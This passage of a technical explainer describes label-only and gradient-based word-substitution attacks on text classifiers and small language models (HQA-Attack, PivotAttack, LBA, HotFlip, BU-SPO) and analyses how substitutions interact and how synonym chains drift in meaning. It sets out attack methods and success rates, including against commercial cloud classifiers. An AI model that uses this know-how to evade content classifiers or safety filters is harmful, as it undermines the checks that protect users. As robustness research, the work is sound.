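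With a recomputed order, the attack also restores "box" first. Restoring "office" now raises the similarity more than restoring "dull" would, because it completes the phrase "box office". The attack therefore restores "office" and ends with "A boring film that died at the box office", which has a similarity of 0.94. Both final texts differ from the original in one word, but only this one reads naturally.

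HQA-Attack recomputes the scores after every successful restoration. If the best restoration would bring back the correct label, it tries the next best, and it stops when every remaining restoration would do so. With ten changed words, this may take up to 55 queries, while the fixed order needs at most 20 (ten to score the words and ten to restore them).

Liu and colleagues tested the new restoration routine separately by putting it into LeapAttack, an existing label-only attack, and running it against a convolutional network, which classifies texts from short runs of words. Similarity rose from 0.72 to 0.75 on AG News and from 0.90 to 0.91 on IMDB, and the share of changed words fell slightly. The routine helps a little, but some of the gain may come from continuing after a failed restoration.

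HQA-Attack then searches for better synonyms for the words that are still changed. At each position, it samples five synonyms of the original word and picks the one that gives the highest similarity while keeping the label wrong. It then samples five neighbours of that word and uses the sentence encoder to estimate which direction in the vector space increases similarity. This estimate takes no queries. It then picks a synonym of the original word that lies in that direction and keeps the label wrong. If repeated attempts bring no improvement, it returns to an earlier misclassified text.

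Liu and colleagues compared four label-only attacks on BERT with a limit of 1,000 queries per text. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack both estimate directions in the vector space. The table shows the similarity of the finished texts, with the share of changed words in brackets.

| Dataset | Maheshwary and colleagues | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.63 (14.5%) | 0.67 (11.9%) | 0.62 (14.6%) | 0.74 (11.1%) |
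| AG News | 0.61 (17.8%) | 0.63 (15.8%) | 0.63 (16.1%) | 0.74 (11.0%) |
| IMDB | 0.83 (5.6%) | 0.85 (5.2%) | 0.84 (5.0%) | 0.89 (3.6%) |
| SNLI | 0.36 (18.5%) | 0.39 (16.6%) | 0.35 (19.9%) | 0.54 (16.0%) |

All four attacks use the same random start, which decides whether an attack succeeds, so on each dataset they left BERT with the same accuracy, between 0.1% and 2.8%. The differences in the table come from what each attack did after the start. How much the changes add up in the final text therefore depends on how the attack moves back toward the original text as well as on where it starts.

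An attack can change more words than another and still produce text more similar to the original. Against T5, a language model from 2019, HQA-Attack changed 10.4% of the words in questions from Yahoo Answers and TextHoaxer changed 7.7%, but HQA-Attack's texts had higher similarity (0.69 against 0.65). Liu and colleagues also attacked the commercial text classifiers of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, using 100 film reviews and 350 queries each. HQA-Attack and TextHoaxer changed almost the same share of words on both services, but HQA-Attack's similarity was about 0.05 or 0.06 higher (0.82 against 0.76 on Google's).

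*SSPAttack*, an earlier attack from the same group (Liu, Xu and colleagues), is simpler. It restores original words in an order computed once per round. For each word that has to stay changed, it picks one synonym that keeps the label wrong as an anchor. It then tries the synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word, starting with those most similar to the original, and swaps in the first that keeps the label wrong.

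It's unclear whether SSPAttack or HQA-Attack is better, because the HQA-Attack experiments didn't include SSPAttack. SSPAttack reached a similarity of 0.91 on IMDB with 2.5% of the words changed, which looks better than HQA-Attack's result. But the two papers report different scores on AG News even for their shared baseline, the attack of Maheshwary and colleagues, which scored 0.69 in one and 0.61 in the other.

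### PivotAttack: starting from the decisive words

A random start changes many words that the attack then has to restore, and each check uses a query. PivotAttack, by Liang and colleagues, starts from the original text instead. It looks for a *pivot set*, a small group of words that keeps the label from changing, and changes those words first.

To find one, the attack keeps a candidate set $S$ intact, randomly masks other words, and checks how often the label survives:

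$$p_S = \Pr\,[\,F(Z) = F(X)\,],$$

where $Z$ is a randomly masked version of the text that keeps all the words in $S$. A single label shows only which side of the boundary a text is on, but the share of masked versions that keep the label can take many values. The attacker has in effect rebuilt a rough score out of labels.

The attack starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the word that raises $p_S$ most, until $p_S$ reaches 0.85. In a phrase praising "one great character interaction", the best single word was "great", but $p_S$ passed the threshold only after the attack added "character". The attack scores each candidate together with the words already chosen, so it can find words that matter in combination.

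Estimating $p_S$ for every candidate would use up the queries quickly. PivotAttack treats the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a limited number of trials must be divided among options with unknown payoffs. It uses up to 80% of its total queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. The method has a statistical guarantee, but it is very weak under the published settings, which require only a 15% probability that the chosen set really meets the threshold.

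PivotAttack then replaces the pivot words with neighbours from the counter-fitted space, choosing the candidate most similar to the original text. It also limits the share of words that can be changed.

Liang and colleagues allowed 100 queries per text. In the table, the first figure is PivotAttack's success rate and the second is the highest rate among seven other label-only attacks. The Gemma 3 model has about 1 billion parameters and the Qwen2.5 model has 1.5 billion. "Prompted" models received only instructions, while "fine-tuned" models were also trained on the task.

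| Target | Yelp | Yahoo Answers | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 16.8% / 14.5% | 42.3% / 41.9% | 50.6% / 48.3% |
| BERT | 9.7% / 9.7% | 39.7% / 39.0% | 47.5% / 41.3% |
| Gemma 3, prompted | 39.8% / 38.6% | 88.7% / 87.5% | 62.2% / 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 16.1% / 14.1% | 93.5% / 93.1% | 44.1% / 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9% / 3.7% | 46.2% / 45.8% | 32.1% / 30.0% |

PivotAttack changed between 0.6% and 1.9% of the words on Yelp and Yahoo Answers, and between 4.8% and 6.4% on MR. Most of its leads over other attacks are small, and on a dataset of Amazon reviews it did worse than another attack against both BERT and the prompted Qwen2.5. The attacks' similarity scores are also close. On Yelp with BERT as the target, PivotAttack scored 0.995 and the five others measured scored 0.993 or 0.994. Changing one or two words in a review of over 130 words barely affects a sentence encoder's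 output, so all the attacks score high.

The 93.5% success rate on Yahoo Answers is less alarming than it looks, because the prompted Qwen2.5 assigned only 23.7% of the questions to the correct topic, out of ten, before any attack. The paper defines success as the proportion of examples misclassified but doesn't say whether it excludes those the model already got wrong. If it includes them, they account for most of the 93.5%.

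When Liang and colleagues replaced the pivot set with random words, the attack's success rate against the LSTM fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on MR. So finding the decisive words helps, but much of the attack's success doesn't depend on it.

Changing decisive words is also risky because it can change the text's actual sentiment, in which case the altered text is no longer an adversarial example. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", the pivot set is "hard" and "resist", and Liang and colleagues say that a change to these words destroys the positive sentiment.

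### LBA: sampling on a small budget

HQA-Attack's restoration routine is still greedy, because it never undoes a restoration. If "dull" had scored 0.73 instead of 0.70 at the start of the worked example, the attack would have restored it first. It would then have had to leave one of the two words in "box office" changed, and could not have found the best text.

*LBA* replaces the greedy search with a random walk that can return to earlier positions. It begins with the usual random start and restores some of the original words. Each step then proposes a random synonym at one of the positions changed at the start. From "A dull film that died at the box bureau", it could change "dull" back to "boring" and then restore "office".

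The attack decides whether to accept a proposal with the Metropolis-Hastings rule that MHA also uses, but without confidence scores. It gives each text a weight

$$\pi(x) = A(x)\,Q(x).$$

$A$ is higher if changes at the position just altered have often produced a wrong label earlier in the run. $Q$ measures quality. Half of it depends on how many changes the attack has undone since the start, a quarter on sentence similarity, and the rest on grammar and fluency. The attack computes the weight before it queries the classifier, so a rejected proposal uses no queries. In a test on MR, the full method changed 14.0% of the words, compared with 16.6% without $A$ and 19.6% without $Q$.

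The smallest budgets ranged from 50 queries for short reviews to 400 for long ones. The table shows the share of words changed in attacks against BERT on 500 texts per dataset, with similarity in brackets.

| Dataset (queries) | Success rate, all three | TextHoaxer | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (50) | 90.7% | 21.6% (0.79) | 25.2% (0.76) | 14.0% (0.85) |
| AG News (100) | 78.0% | 25.4% (0.79) | 33.7% (0.72) | 14.3% (0.85) |
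| Yelp (200) | 97.1% | 17.2% (0.86) | 23.7% (0.79) | 8.2% (0.93) |
| IMDB (400) | 87.3% | 14.1% (0.90) | 17.9% (0.86) | 4.2% (0.97) |

The success rates are again the same because the attacks share a random start. With so few queries, HQA-Attack can undo few of its changes, and on IMDB it leaves four times as many as LBA. With more queries, the gap narrows on short texts. At 150 queries on MR, both attacks reach a similarity of 0.87, though LBA still changes fewer words (12.1% against 14.4%). On IMDB, LBA is still clearly ahead even at 1,000 queries.

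TextFooler sees the model's scores, but this gave it no advantage on the smallest budget of 50 queries. It succeeded on only 13.7% of the MR reviews, partly because its word ranking uses up many of the queries. A label-only attack with a random start gets a wrong label early and uses the remaining queries to improve the quality of the text. However, TextFooler's few successes were closer to the original reviews, with a similarity of 0.88.

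The LBA tests also included three chat models, prompted to act as classifiers: Llama 2 and Vicuna, both from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and one that the paper calls GPT-4o. (The version name it gives for that one belongs to a small text-to-speech model, so it's uncertain which model the attack faced.) On the smallest budgets, the results for LBA were:

| Target | MR: success | MR: words changed | MR: similarity | Yelp: success | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: similarity |
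|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.6% | 14.9% | 0.83 | 63.1% | 12.9% | 0.88 |
| Vicuna | 96.6% | 11.4% | 0.87 | 74.7% | 9.8% | 0.91 |
| "GPT-4o" | 71.7% | 19.8% | 0.79 | 50.7% | 22.3% | 0.77 |

The model labelled GPT-4o was harder to fool and needed more changes. All these targets, like those of PivotAttack, are much older or smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the figures can't be applied to those leading models.

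Some of the successful attacks probably also changed the text's correct label. GPT-4o gave the original label to 66.2% of the MR reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT on the smallest budget, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Ten volunteers who read 50 of LBA's MR texts, made with 100 queries each, matched the original label 70.4% of the time. They matched it 90.6% of the time on IMDB, where the attack changed a much smaller share of the words.

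Even a text that keeps its label can read strangely. LBA changed "top notch" service to "top buttocks" in a restaurant review that fooled Llama 2.

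## How several substitutions combine inside a classifier

A chain of substitutions is useful to an attacker only if the later ones add something to the first. A convenient measure of what they add is the *margin*, the lead of the correct label over its nearest rival. A classifier computes a raw score $s_j$ for each label $j$ before it converts the scores to confidences. If $y$ is the correct label, the margin of a text $x$ is

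$$M(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} s_j(x),$$

and the label flips when the margin falls below 0. With only two labels, the margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their confidences. In the made-up film review from the start, confidence in "negative" went from 90% to 71%, 58% and 44%. The margin therefore went from 2.20 to 0.90, 0.32 and −0.24, and the three substitutions lowered it by 1.30, 0.57 and 0.56.

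Those figures don't tell us whether "youngsters" was a weaker choice than "horrific" or whether "horrific" had already used up part of its effect. To find out, the attacker has to test each substitution alone as well as both together. Suppose another classifier gives the review a margin of 1.8. Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" lowers the margin by 0.3, and replacing "kids" with "youngsters" lowers it by 0.8. Both together could do any of the following:

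| How the effects combine | Fall from both together | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| They add | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| They overlap | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| They reinforce each other | 2.3 | −0.5 |

The label flips only in the last case. The *interaction* is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. It is 0, −0.2 and +1.2 in the three cases. Two substitutions have only one interaction, but ten form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and each group can have its own interaction.

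Overlap can occur because a text has more than one possible wrong label. Suppose a news classifier scores "World" 1.0 higher than both "Business" and "Sports". One substitution raises the "Business" score by 0.6, and another raises the "Sports" score by 0.6. Either one reduces the margin between "World" and the next-highest label to 0.4, but using both reduces it no further.

How substitutions appear to combine also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. If three substitutions each lower a margin of 3 by 1, confidence in the correct label falls from 95% to 88%, then 73%, then 50%. The effects on the margin add, but the drops in confidence grow from 7 to 15 to 23 percentage points. An attacker who watches only the confidence could wrongly conclude that the substitutions reinforce one another.

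### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, asked when a greedy attacker can count on getting close to the best combination. They define $f(S)$ as the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words at the positions in $S$. This function is *submodular* if, for every set $A$ contained in a larger set $B$ and every position $i$ outside $B$,

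$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\geq\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B).$$

Substitutions have diminishing returns if changing a word adds at least as much to the total effect after a few other changes as it would after those changes and more. Effects that overlap or are purely additive meet this condition, but effects that reinforce each other do not.

Finding the best $m$ positions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. But if $f$ is submodular, greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain.

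The argument for this figure is short. Let $G$ be the gap between the greedy attacker's current score and the score of the best $m$ positions. Adding all $m$ of those positions would close the gap. Because returns diminish, their separate contributions at this point must sum to at least $G$, so at least one of them contributes $G/m$ or more. Greedy search takes the largest contribution available, so each step leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ steps, the remaining fraction is at most

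$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m \leq \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37.$$

For three substitutions it is at most 30%, and for ten at most 35%.

The guarantee applies to the score, so greedy search may still fail to change the label. If the score must rise by 2.5 to flip the label and the best combination would raise it by 3.0, greedy search is guaranteed to raise it by only about 1.9. The function $f$ also uses the best combination of replacements at the chosen positions, which an attack such as TextFooler may not find because it never revises a replacement.

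Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simple kinds of network. One is a convolutional network that applies a set of filters to short windows of words, keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the text, and adds up those responses with fixed weights. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that no weight is negative, and that no permitted replacement lowers any filter's response. The proof also leaves out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, and softmax, which converts scores to confidences.

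Substitutions have diminishing returns in this network because each filter keeps only its strongest response. If one substitution has already raised a filter's response to 5, another that would raise it to 6 adds only 1.

Requiring nonnegative weights excludes an ordinary case. Suppose a filter that responds to "terrible" has a negative weight for the label "positive", and a review uses "terrible" twice. Replacing one changes nothing because the other still produces the filter's strongest response, so the attacker has to replace both to remove the evidence against "positive". A greedy attacker who tests one position at a time sees no gain from either replacement and may never try them together.

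The other network is recurrent, like an LSTM but much simpler, with only one number in memory. Its weights must be positive, and the activation function that transforms this number at each step must never decrease and must flatten as its input grows. An increase caused by an early word then has less effect if other substitutions have already raised the number.

The networks in the paper's experiments didn't meet these conditions. The LSTM had 512 hidden units instead of one, and the convolutional network used dropout even while classifying. The theorem gives a reason greedy attacks can work well, but it doesn't guarantee their results on these classifiers.

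### Why transformers can break the rule

BERT and most current language models are *transformers*, which combine information from different words through *attention*. For each word, an attention step computes weights over the words it can draw on and uses them to average those words' vectors. The weights always add up to 1, so a substitution can change how much every other word counts.

A made-up attention step that averages the scores of only two words can produce the reinforcing case above. Suppose "terrible" and "horrific" each score 2 towards "negative", "kids" scores 1 and "youngsters" scores −3. "Terrible" and "horrific" differ only in that "terrible" receives more attention.

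| Words in the text | Attention to each | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| terrible, kids | 80%, 20% | 1.8 |
| horrific, kids | 50%, 50% | 1.5 |
| terrible, youngsters | 80%, 20% | 1.0 |
| horrific, youngsters | 50%, 50% | −0.5 |

"Youngsters" lowers the margin by 0.8 alongside "terrible" and by 2.0 alongside "horrific", because its share of the attention rises from a fifth to a half. The returns increase, so this step isn't submodular.

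Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a simplified transformer can't represent an additive model, which gives each word a weight and sums the weights. The only exceptions are trivial models whose output is constant or depends only on the first word. In an additive model, repeating a word with a positive weight must keep raising the output. The transformer, given the same word once, twice or ten times, averages identical vectors and produces the same output each time.

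The proof leaves out the word-order information that real transformers use, and it compares texts of different lengths. Word substitutions keep the length the same, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the effects of a particular set of substitutions add up. It also doesn't show whether an interaction helps or hinders the attacker. But it does undermine the assumption that one score per word can predict a transformer's output for any combination of words.

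### Estimating effects from gradients

An attacker with full access to the model can estimate the effect of every possible substitution without trying each one. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues developed this method in *HotFlip* (2017), mainly for single-letter changes. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched a news classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech".

The method represents each position by a list with a 1 for the letter or word that is there and a 0 for every other. It then computes the gradient of the *loss* $J$, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse. The estimated effect of replacing $a$ with $b$ at position $i$ is

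$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate of how much each replacement at each position would change the loss. This is a *first-order estimate*, meaning it treats the loss as linear around the current text.

Adding up several such estimates from the original text assumes that the substitutions don't interact. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the input at position $i$, $g_i$ the gradient there, and $H_{ij}$ the rate at which a change at position $j$ alters the gradient at position $i$. For a smooth loss, the next level of approximation is

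$$J(x+\delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i^{\top}\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i^{\top} H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^{\top} H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

The summed estimate includes only the $g_i$ terms. It leaves out one term for each changed word and one for each pair of changed words, which makes three missing terms for two substitutions and 55 for ten. Some of the missing terms may cancel, but if most have the same sign, the total error grows roughly with the square of the number of substitutions.

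HotFlip avoids part of the error by computing a new gradient after each change. It scores a chain of $n$ changes as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\partial J(x_{t-1})}{\partial c_t},$$

where $c_t$ is the change made at step $t$ and $x_{t-1}$ is the text just before that step. The new gradient at $x_1$ already reflects how $c_1$ altered the effect of $c_2$. In the approximation above, this restores the pair terms and leaves out only the terms for single words.

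Even the estimate for one substitution can be badly wrong. Lei and colleagues point out that synonyms may have vectors that lie far apart, and that common activation functions have kinks where a straight line fits poorly. *White-to-Black* (2019) therefore adds a check to HotFlip that runs the model on promising altered sentences to get their real scores, which slows the search.

Lei and colleagues compared three ways of choosing substitutions. All three used the same substitution sets and could change at most 20% of the words. The first relied on first-order estimates, and the second was a greedy search that tested replacements one word at a time. The third, their own method, used gradients only to pick up to five promising positions per round, then tried combinations of replacements at those positions. The table shows success rates against the convolutional network.

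| Dataset | First-order estimate | Greedy, one word at a time | Up to five words jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and real news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The estimates did much worse than real tests. It is less clear how much of the joint search's advantage comes from interactions between words. Dropout made the network's output vary at random, and Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of a single replacement. Five replacements at once produce a larger change, which is easier to detect even if their effects simply add up.

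### What a fixed order misses

If the effects of substitutions added up, the attacker could measure each substitution once and apply them from largest effect to smallest. No other choice of the same number of positions would lower the margin more. If reconsidering the order lowers the margin further, this suggests that the substitutions interact, provided that the fixed order sorts them by effect.

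Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, report that substituting words in a fixed order sometimes fails where a smaller set of substitutions succeeds. For example, replacing the three top-ranked words may leave the label unchanged, while replacing only the first and third flips it. The second substitution must then counteract the others, although it looked useful when tested alone. Yang and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

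The BU-SPO attack chooses the best replacement for each position in advance, but decides the order during the attack. It tries each replacement alone and keeps the most effective one, then tries that one together with each of the others, and continues adding replacements this way. Its name refers to bigrams and unigrams because it can replace two-word phrases as well as single words. In one news item, replacing "New York" with "Empire State" was enough to change an LSTM's label from "Business" to "Sci/Tech".

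A version limited to single words and WordNet synonyms allows a fairer test of the order. The table compares it with PWWS, an attack that also uses WordNet synonyms but ranks the words only once. Both could replace at most 20 words. Each cell gives the average number of words replaced, with the success rate in brackets.

| Target | Fixed order (PWWS) | Order chosen at each step |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | 5.87 (90.6%) | 4.50 (95.6%) |
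| IMDB, LSTM | 7.84 (82.6%) | 6.21 (90.8%) |
| AG News, convolutional network | 6.03 (82.0%) | 4.82 (85.8%) |
| AG News, LSTM | 7.72 (76.8%) | 5.97 (81.1%) |

Choosing the next word at each step changed one to two fewer words per text than following PWWS's fixed order, and it succeeded more often. Interaction between substitutions probably explains some of this, but PWWS ranks words by both their importance and the effect of their best synonym, so its order may not have been the best fixed order. Greedy search also beat a single ranked pass in the tests by Yoo and colleagues, but interaction may not explain all of that lead either, because the pass ranked words by the effect of deleting them, which can differ from the effect of replacing them.

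The full BU-SPO attack needed 2.58 replacements per review against the IMDB LSTM. It also had much more freedom in choosing substitutes, since it could use HowNet and replace a name with another of the same type that was common in reviews with other labels. The lower count therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the search method.

### How many words a successful attack changes

Attack papers usually report an average perturbation rate, but the number of changed words can vary widely between attacks. In 2019, Jia and colleagues counted the words changed each time the genetic attack succeeded against a convolutional network, using 1,000 IMDB reviews. Some attacks changed only a couple of words. In one review, replacing "found" with "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than" turned a negative prediction positive. Others changed many more words, including one that made 15 changes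 and replaced "looked very cheesy" with "seemed supremely dorky" in the description of a creature.

In 92% of the successful attacks, the network's confidence in the correct label was above 70% before any word was changed, so most of these reviews were not borderline cases. The counts may still overstate how many changes were necessary, because the genetic attack doesn't check whether each one was needed. Training the network against all combinations of substitutions almost eliminated the errors that needed many changes. The attack then either succeeded with a couple of words or failed, which suggests that small effects had been accumulating in the ordinarily trained network.

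In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) counted how often changing a single word is enough to fool BERT. The datasets they used included AG News and MR, a set of short film reviews. BAE, one of the attacks they tested, takes its new words from a masked language model.

| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: successes with one change | MR: success rate | MR: successes with one change |
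|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

TextFooler needed only one substitution to change the classifier's prediction for about 11% of the correctly classified AG News texts, and two or more for another 54%. For the film reviews, the shares were 36% and 37%. Interactions between substitutions can matter only in the texts that need at least two.

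Xu and colleagues also defined a measure for individual words, the *single-word flip capability*:

$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{number of correctly classified texts that } w \text{ can flip}}{\text{number of correctly classified texts}}.$$

A word can flip a text if substituting it for a single word somewhere in the text changes the classifier's label. The fraction of texts a word can flip is its $\kappa$. The classifier's robustness to single-word changes, $\rho$, is 1 minus the average of $\kappa$ over the vocabulary.

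Computing $\kappa$ exactly for BERT took 197 hours on a GPU for AG News and 115 hours for MR. A faster method masks each position, uses the gradient there to estimate the effect of every word, and checks the most promising replacements on the real classifier. This gives a lower bound on $\kappa$, since it can miss replacements whose effects it underestimates.

In the exact measurement, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip the classifier's prediction on at least 6.5% of the AG News texts and 12.4% of the film reviews in MR. The most powerful 0.1% of words could flip up to 38.7% of predictions on AG News and 49.4% on MR. The value of $\rho$ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR, so a randomly chosen word could flip the prediction on a randomly chosen text about 9% of the time on AG News and 16% on MR.

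These figures are less alarming than they look because $\kappa$ doesn't require the new word to resemble the old one. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" counts as a flip even when the new label is correct. Xu and colleagues then built an attack from the 50 words with the highest $\kappa$. The replacements still didn't have to be synonyms, but the attack kept only altered texts whose sentence-encoder similarity to the original exceeded 0.8. With one change per text, it succeeded on 82.7% of the AG News texts and 93.5% of the film reviews.

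Ebrahimi and colleagues got a very different result in 2017 with stricter rules. They attacked a convolutional network that classified film-review sentences, allowing only substitutes with the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8. One or two substitutions fooled the network on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. The models and datasets differ, so the gap isn't due to the rules alone. But an attacker limited to close synonyms has fewer substitutions that are strong on their own, and so depends more on how several weak ones combine.

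### Measuring interactions in transformers

Recent work on explaining language models has measured interactions directly, by masking words instead of replacing them. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write a model's output under a masking pattern $\mathbf{m}$ as a sum over sets of words:

$$f(\mathbf{m}) = \sum_{\mathbf{k}} (-1)^{\langle \mathbf{m},\mathbf{k}\rangle} F(\mathbf{k}).$$

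Each $\mathbf{k}$ stands for one set of words, and the sign in front of $F(\mathbf{k})$ flips each time another word in that set is masked. If the words' effects were purely additive, $F(\mathbf{k})$ would be zero for every set of two or more words.

In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", masking "never" turns the sentiment score negative, because "fails to impress" remains. Explanations that give each word a separate score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which implies that masking both would lower the score even further. But the words that remain contain no criticism, so the two words have to be treated as a pair.

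Kang and colleagues tested their method on film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on questions about longer passages with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. On long inputs, the method reproduced the models' outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each word or sentence separately. Few of the possible interactions were important, and most of those involved fewer than five parts of the input.

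These results show that interactions in transformers are large enough to measure, but not how large they are when words are replaced with synonyms. The accuracy test used random masks, which hide about half of the input on average. Replacing "movie" with "film" changes the input far less, so the interactions could be weaker or involve different words.

Butler (2025) adds in *ProxySPEX* that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. If substitutions behave the same way, an attacker can often find a strong combination step by step, because some of its parts already have an effect. The two uses of "terrible" in the convolutional network, where neither replacement has an effect without the other, would then be an exception.

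## Why repeated near-synonyms lose the original meaning

Substitutions add up in a text's meaning as well as in a classifier's scores. The earlier chain from "terrible" to "striking" turned criticism into praise because the last word in a chain may have little in common with the first, even if each word is similar to the one before it. In mathematical terms, "means nearly the same as" is not *transitive*, unlike "has as many letters as", which holds between the first and last words whenever it holds at every step.

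### How far similarity can fall

Two towns that are each 10 km from a third can be at most 20 km apart, because the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through another point. This rule, called the *triangle inequality*, limits how far a chain can get from its start when each step has a known length.

The usual "cosine distance", 1 minus the cosine, breaks the triangle inequality, as Schubert (2021) explains in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*. Suppose word B's vector lies 30 degrees from word A's, and word C's lies another 30 degrees beyond B's. The cosine distance is 0.13 for each step but 0.50 from A to C, almost twice the sum of the two steps. A chain of substitutions can therefore move further from the original word than the sum of its step distances.

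The angles themselves do obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between A and C is at most the sum of the angles for the two steps. If each of $k$ steps has a cosine of at least $c$, the cosine between the original word $w_0$ and the final word $w_k$ satisfies

$$\cos(w_0, w_k) \;\geq\; \cos(k \cdot \arccos c),$$

as long as $k \cdot \arccos c$ is no more than 180 degrees. After that, the final vector could point in any direction.

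With a cosine of 0.9, for example, each step can turn the vector by 25.8 degrees. Two steps can turn it by 51.7 degrees, which gives a cosine of 0.62. The table shows this worst case next to a milder one, in which the steps go in unrelated directions.

| Cosine at each step | Two steps, worst case | Three steps, worst case | Two steps, unrelated directions | Three steps, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
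| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

A cosine of −1 means that the final vector points in exactly the opposite direction to the original. (Schubert's text gives 0 for two steps at 0.5, but his formula gives −0.5, since two angles of 60 degrees make 120.)

The milder figures come from a range that Schubert derives for two steps with cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$:

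$$c_1c_2 - \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)} \;\leq\; \cos(A,C) \;\leq\; c_1c_2 + \sqrt{(1-c_1^2)(1-c_2^2)}.$$

The cosine is lowest when the second step continues in the same direction as the first, and highest when it turns back towards A. If the second step is at right angles to the first, the cosine is exactly $c_1c_2$. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so a chain of $k$ unrelated steps, each with cosine $c$, has a cosine of about $c^k$. At 0.9 per step, the cosine falls below 0.5 after seven unrelated steps, or after three in the worst case, where every step continues in the same direction.

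Real chains of substitutions probably drift further from the original meaning than random steps would, but less far than the worst case, where every step goes in the same direction. The vocabulary may not have a suitable word at every point along that straight path. Still, an attack that picks every replacement to make "negative" less likely may well keep moving away from critical words.

The bound also shows that an attack can drift further from the original word if it looks up neighbours of its latest replacement instead of neighbours of the original. TextFooler requires each replacement to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original word. If it compared each replacement with the previous one instead, two steps could turn the vector by 91 degrees. Counter-fitting only aims to keep antonyms at least 90 degrees apart, so two steps could be enough to reach an antonym.

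The genetic attack looks up neighbours of the word currently in the text, even if that word is already a replacement. For vectors of length 1, its distance limit of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine of 0.875, or an angle of 29 degrees. Four replacements at the same position could therefore produce a word whose vector is more than 90 degrees from the original's.

### How synonyms connect a whole vocabulary

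The bound describes what the geometry allows. To test a real vocabulary, Jia and colleagues took 50,000 words with counter-fitted vectors and grouped together words connected by any number of steps from neighbour to neighbour. They wanted to know whether a model could treat connected words as the same word, an idea behind some defences.

The largest group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". This was about three quarters of the 25,611 words that had neighbours; another 24,389 had none. Counter-fitting works on pairs of words and doesn't check whether a chain of other words connects two antonyms.

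A chain of synonyms can lose the original meaning even if no single link is absurd. The group of words reachable from "good" keeps growing until few new words are left if each newly reached word leads to more than one new word on average. If the average is below one, the group soon stops growing. Links between groups matter most, because one link between two groups of 100 synonyms is enough to merge them into a group of 200.

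The same pattern appears in WordNet, which lexicographers compiled by hand. *Using WordNet to Measure Semantic Orientations of Adjectives* (Kamps, Marx and colleagues, 2004) connected words only if WordNet listed them as synonyms. The largest connected group of adjectives had 5,427 words, a quarter of all adjectives, and the next largest had 30. The largest group of verbs had 6,365 words, 57% of all verbs, and the next largest had 14. Kamps and colleagues relate this to the finding that random networks form one giant group once they have enough links.

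Two words in the same group could still be hundreds of steps apart. In thesauri, they usually aren't. Motter, de Moura and colleagues (2002), in *Topology of the conceptual network of language*, studied a thesaurus with 30,244 entries, linking two words if either appeared in the other's entry. Each word had about 60 links, and the average distance between two words was 3.16 steps. Starting from an average word, the shortest paths to the others had these lengths:

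| Steps needed | Share of the words |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 65.3% |
| 4 | 23.8% |
| 5 or more | under 1% |

Paths between words are short largely because the number of reachable words multiplies with each step. If each word had 60 neighbours with no overlap, two steps would reach 3,600 words and three would reach 216,000, far more than the thesaurus contains. The overlap is in fact large, since two neighbours of the same word were also neighbours of each other 53% of the time, compared with 0.2% in a random network of the same size. Even so, the average distance between words was only slightly longer than the random network's 2.5 steps. Most links stay among related words, but enough lead elsewhere to keep the paths short.

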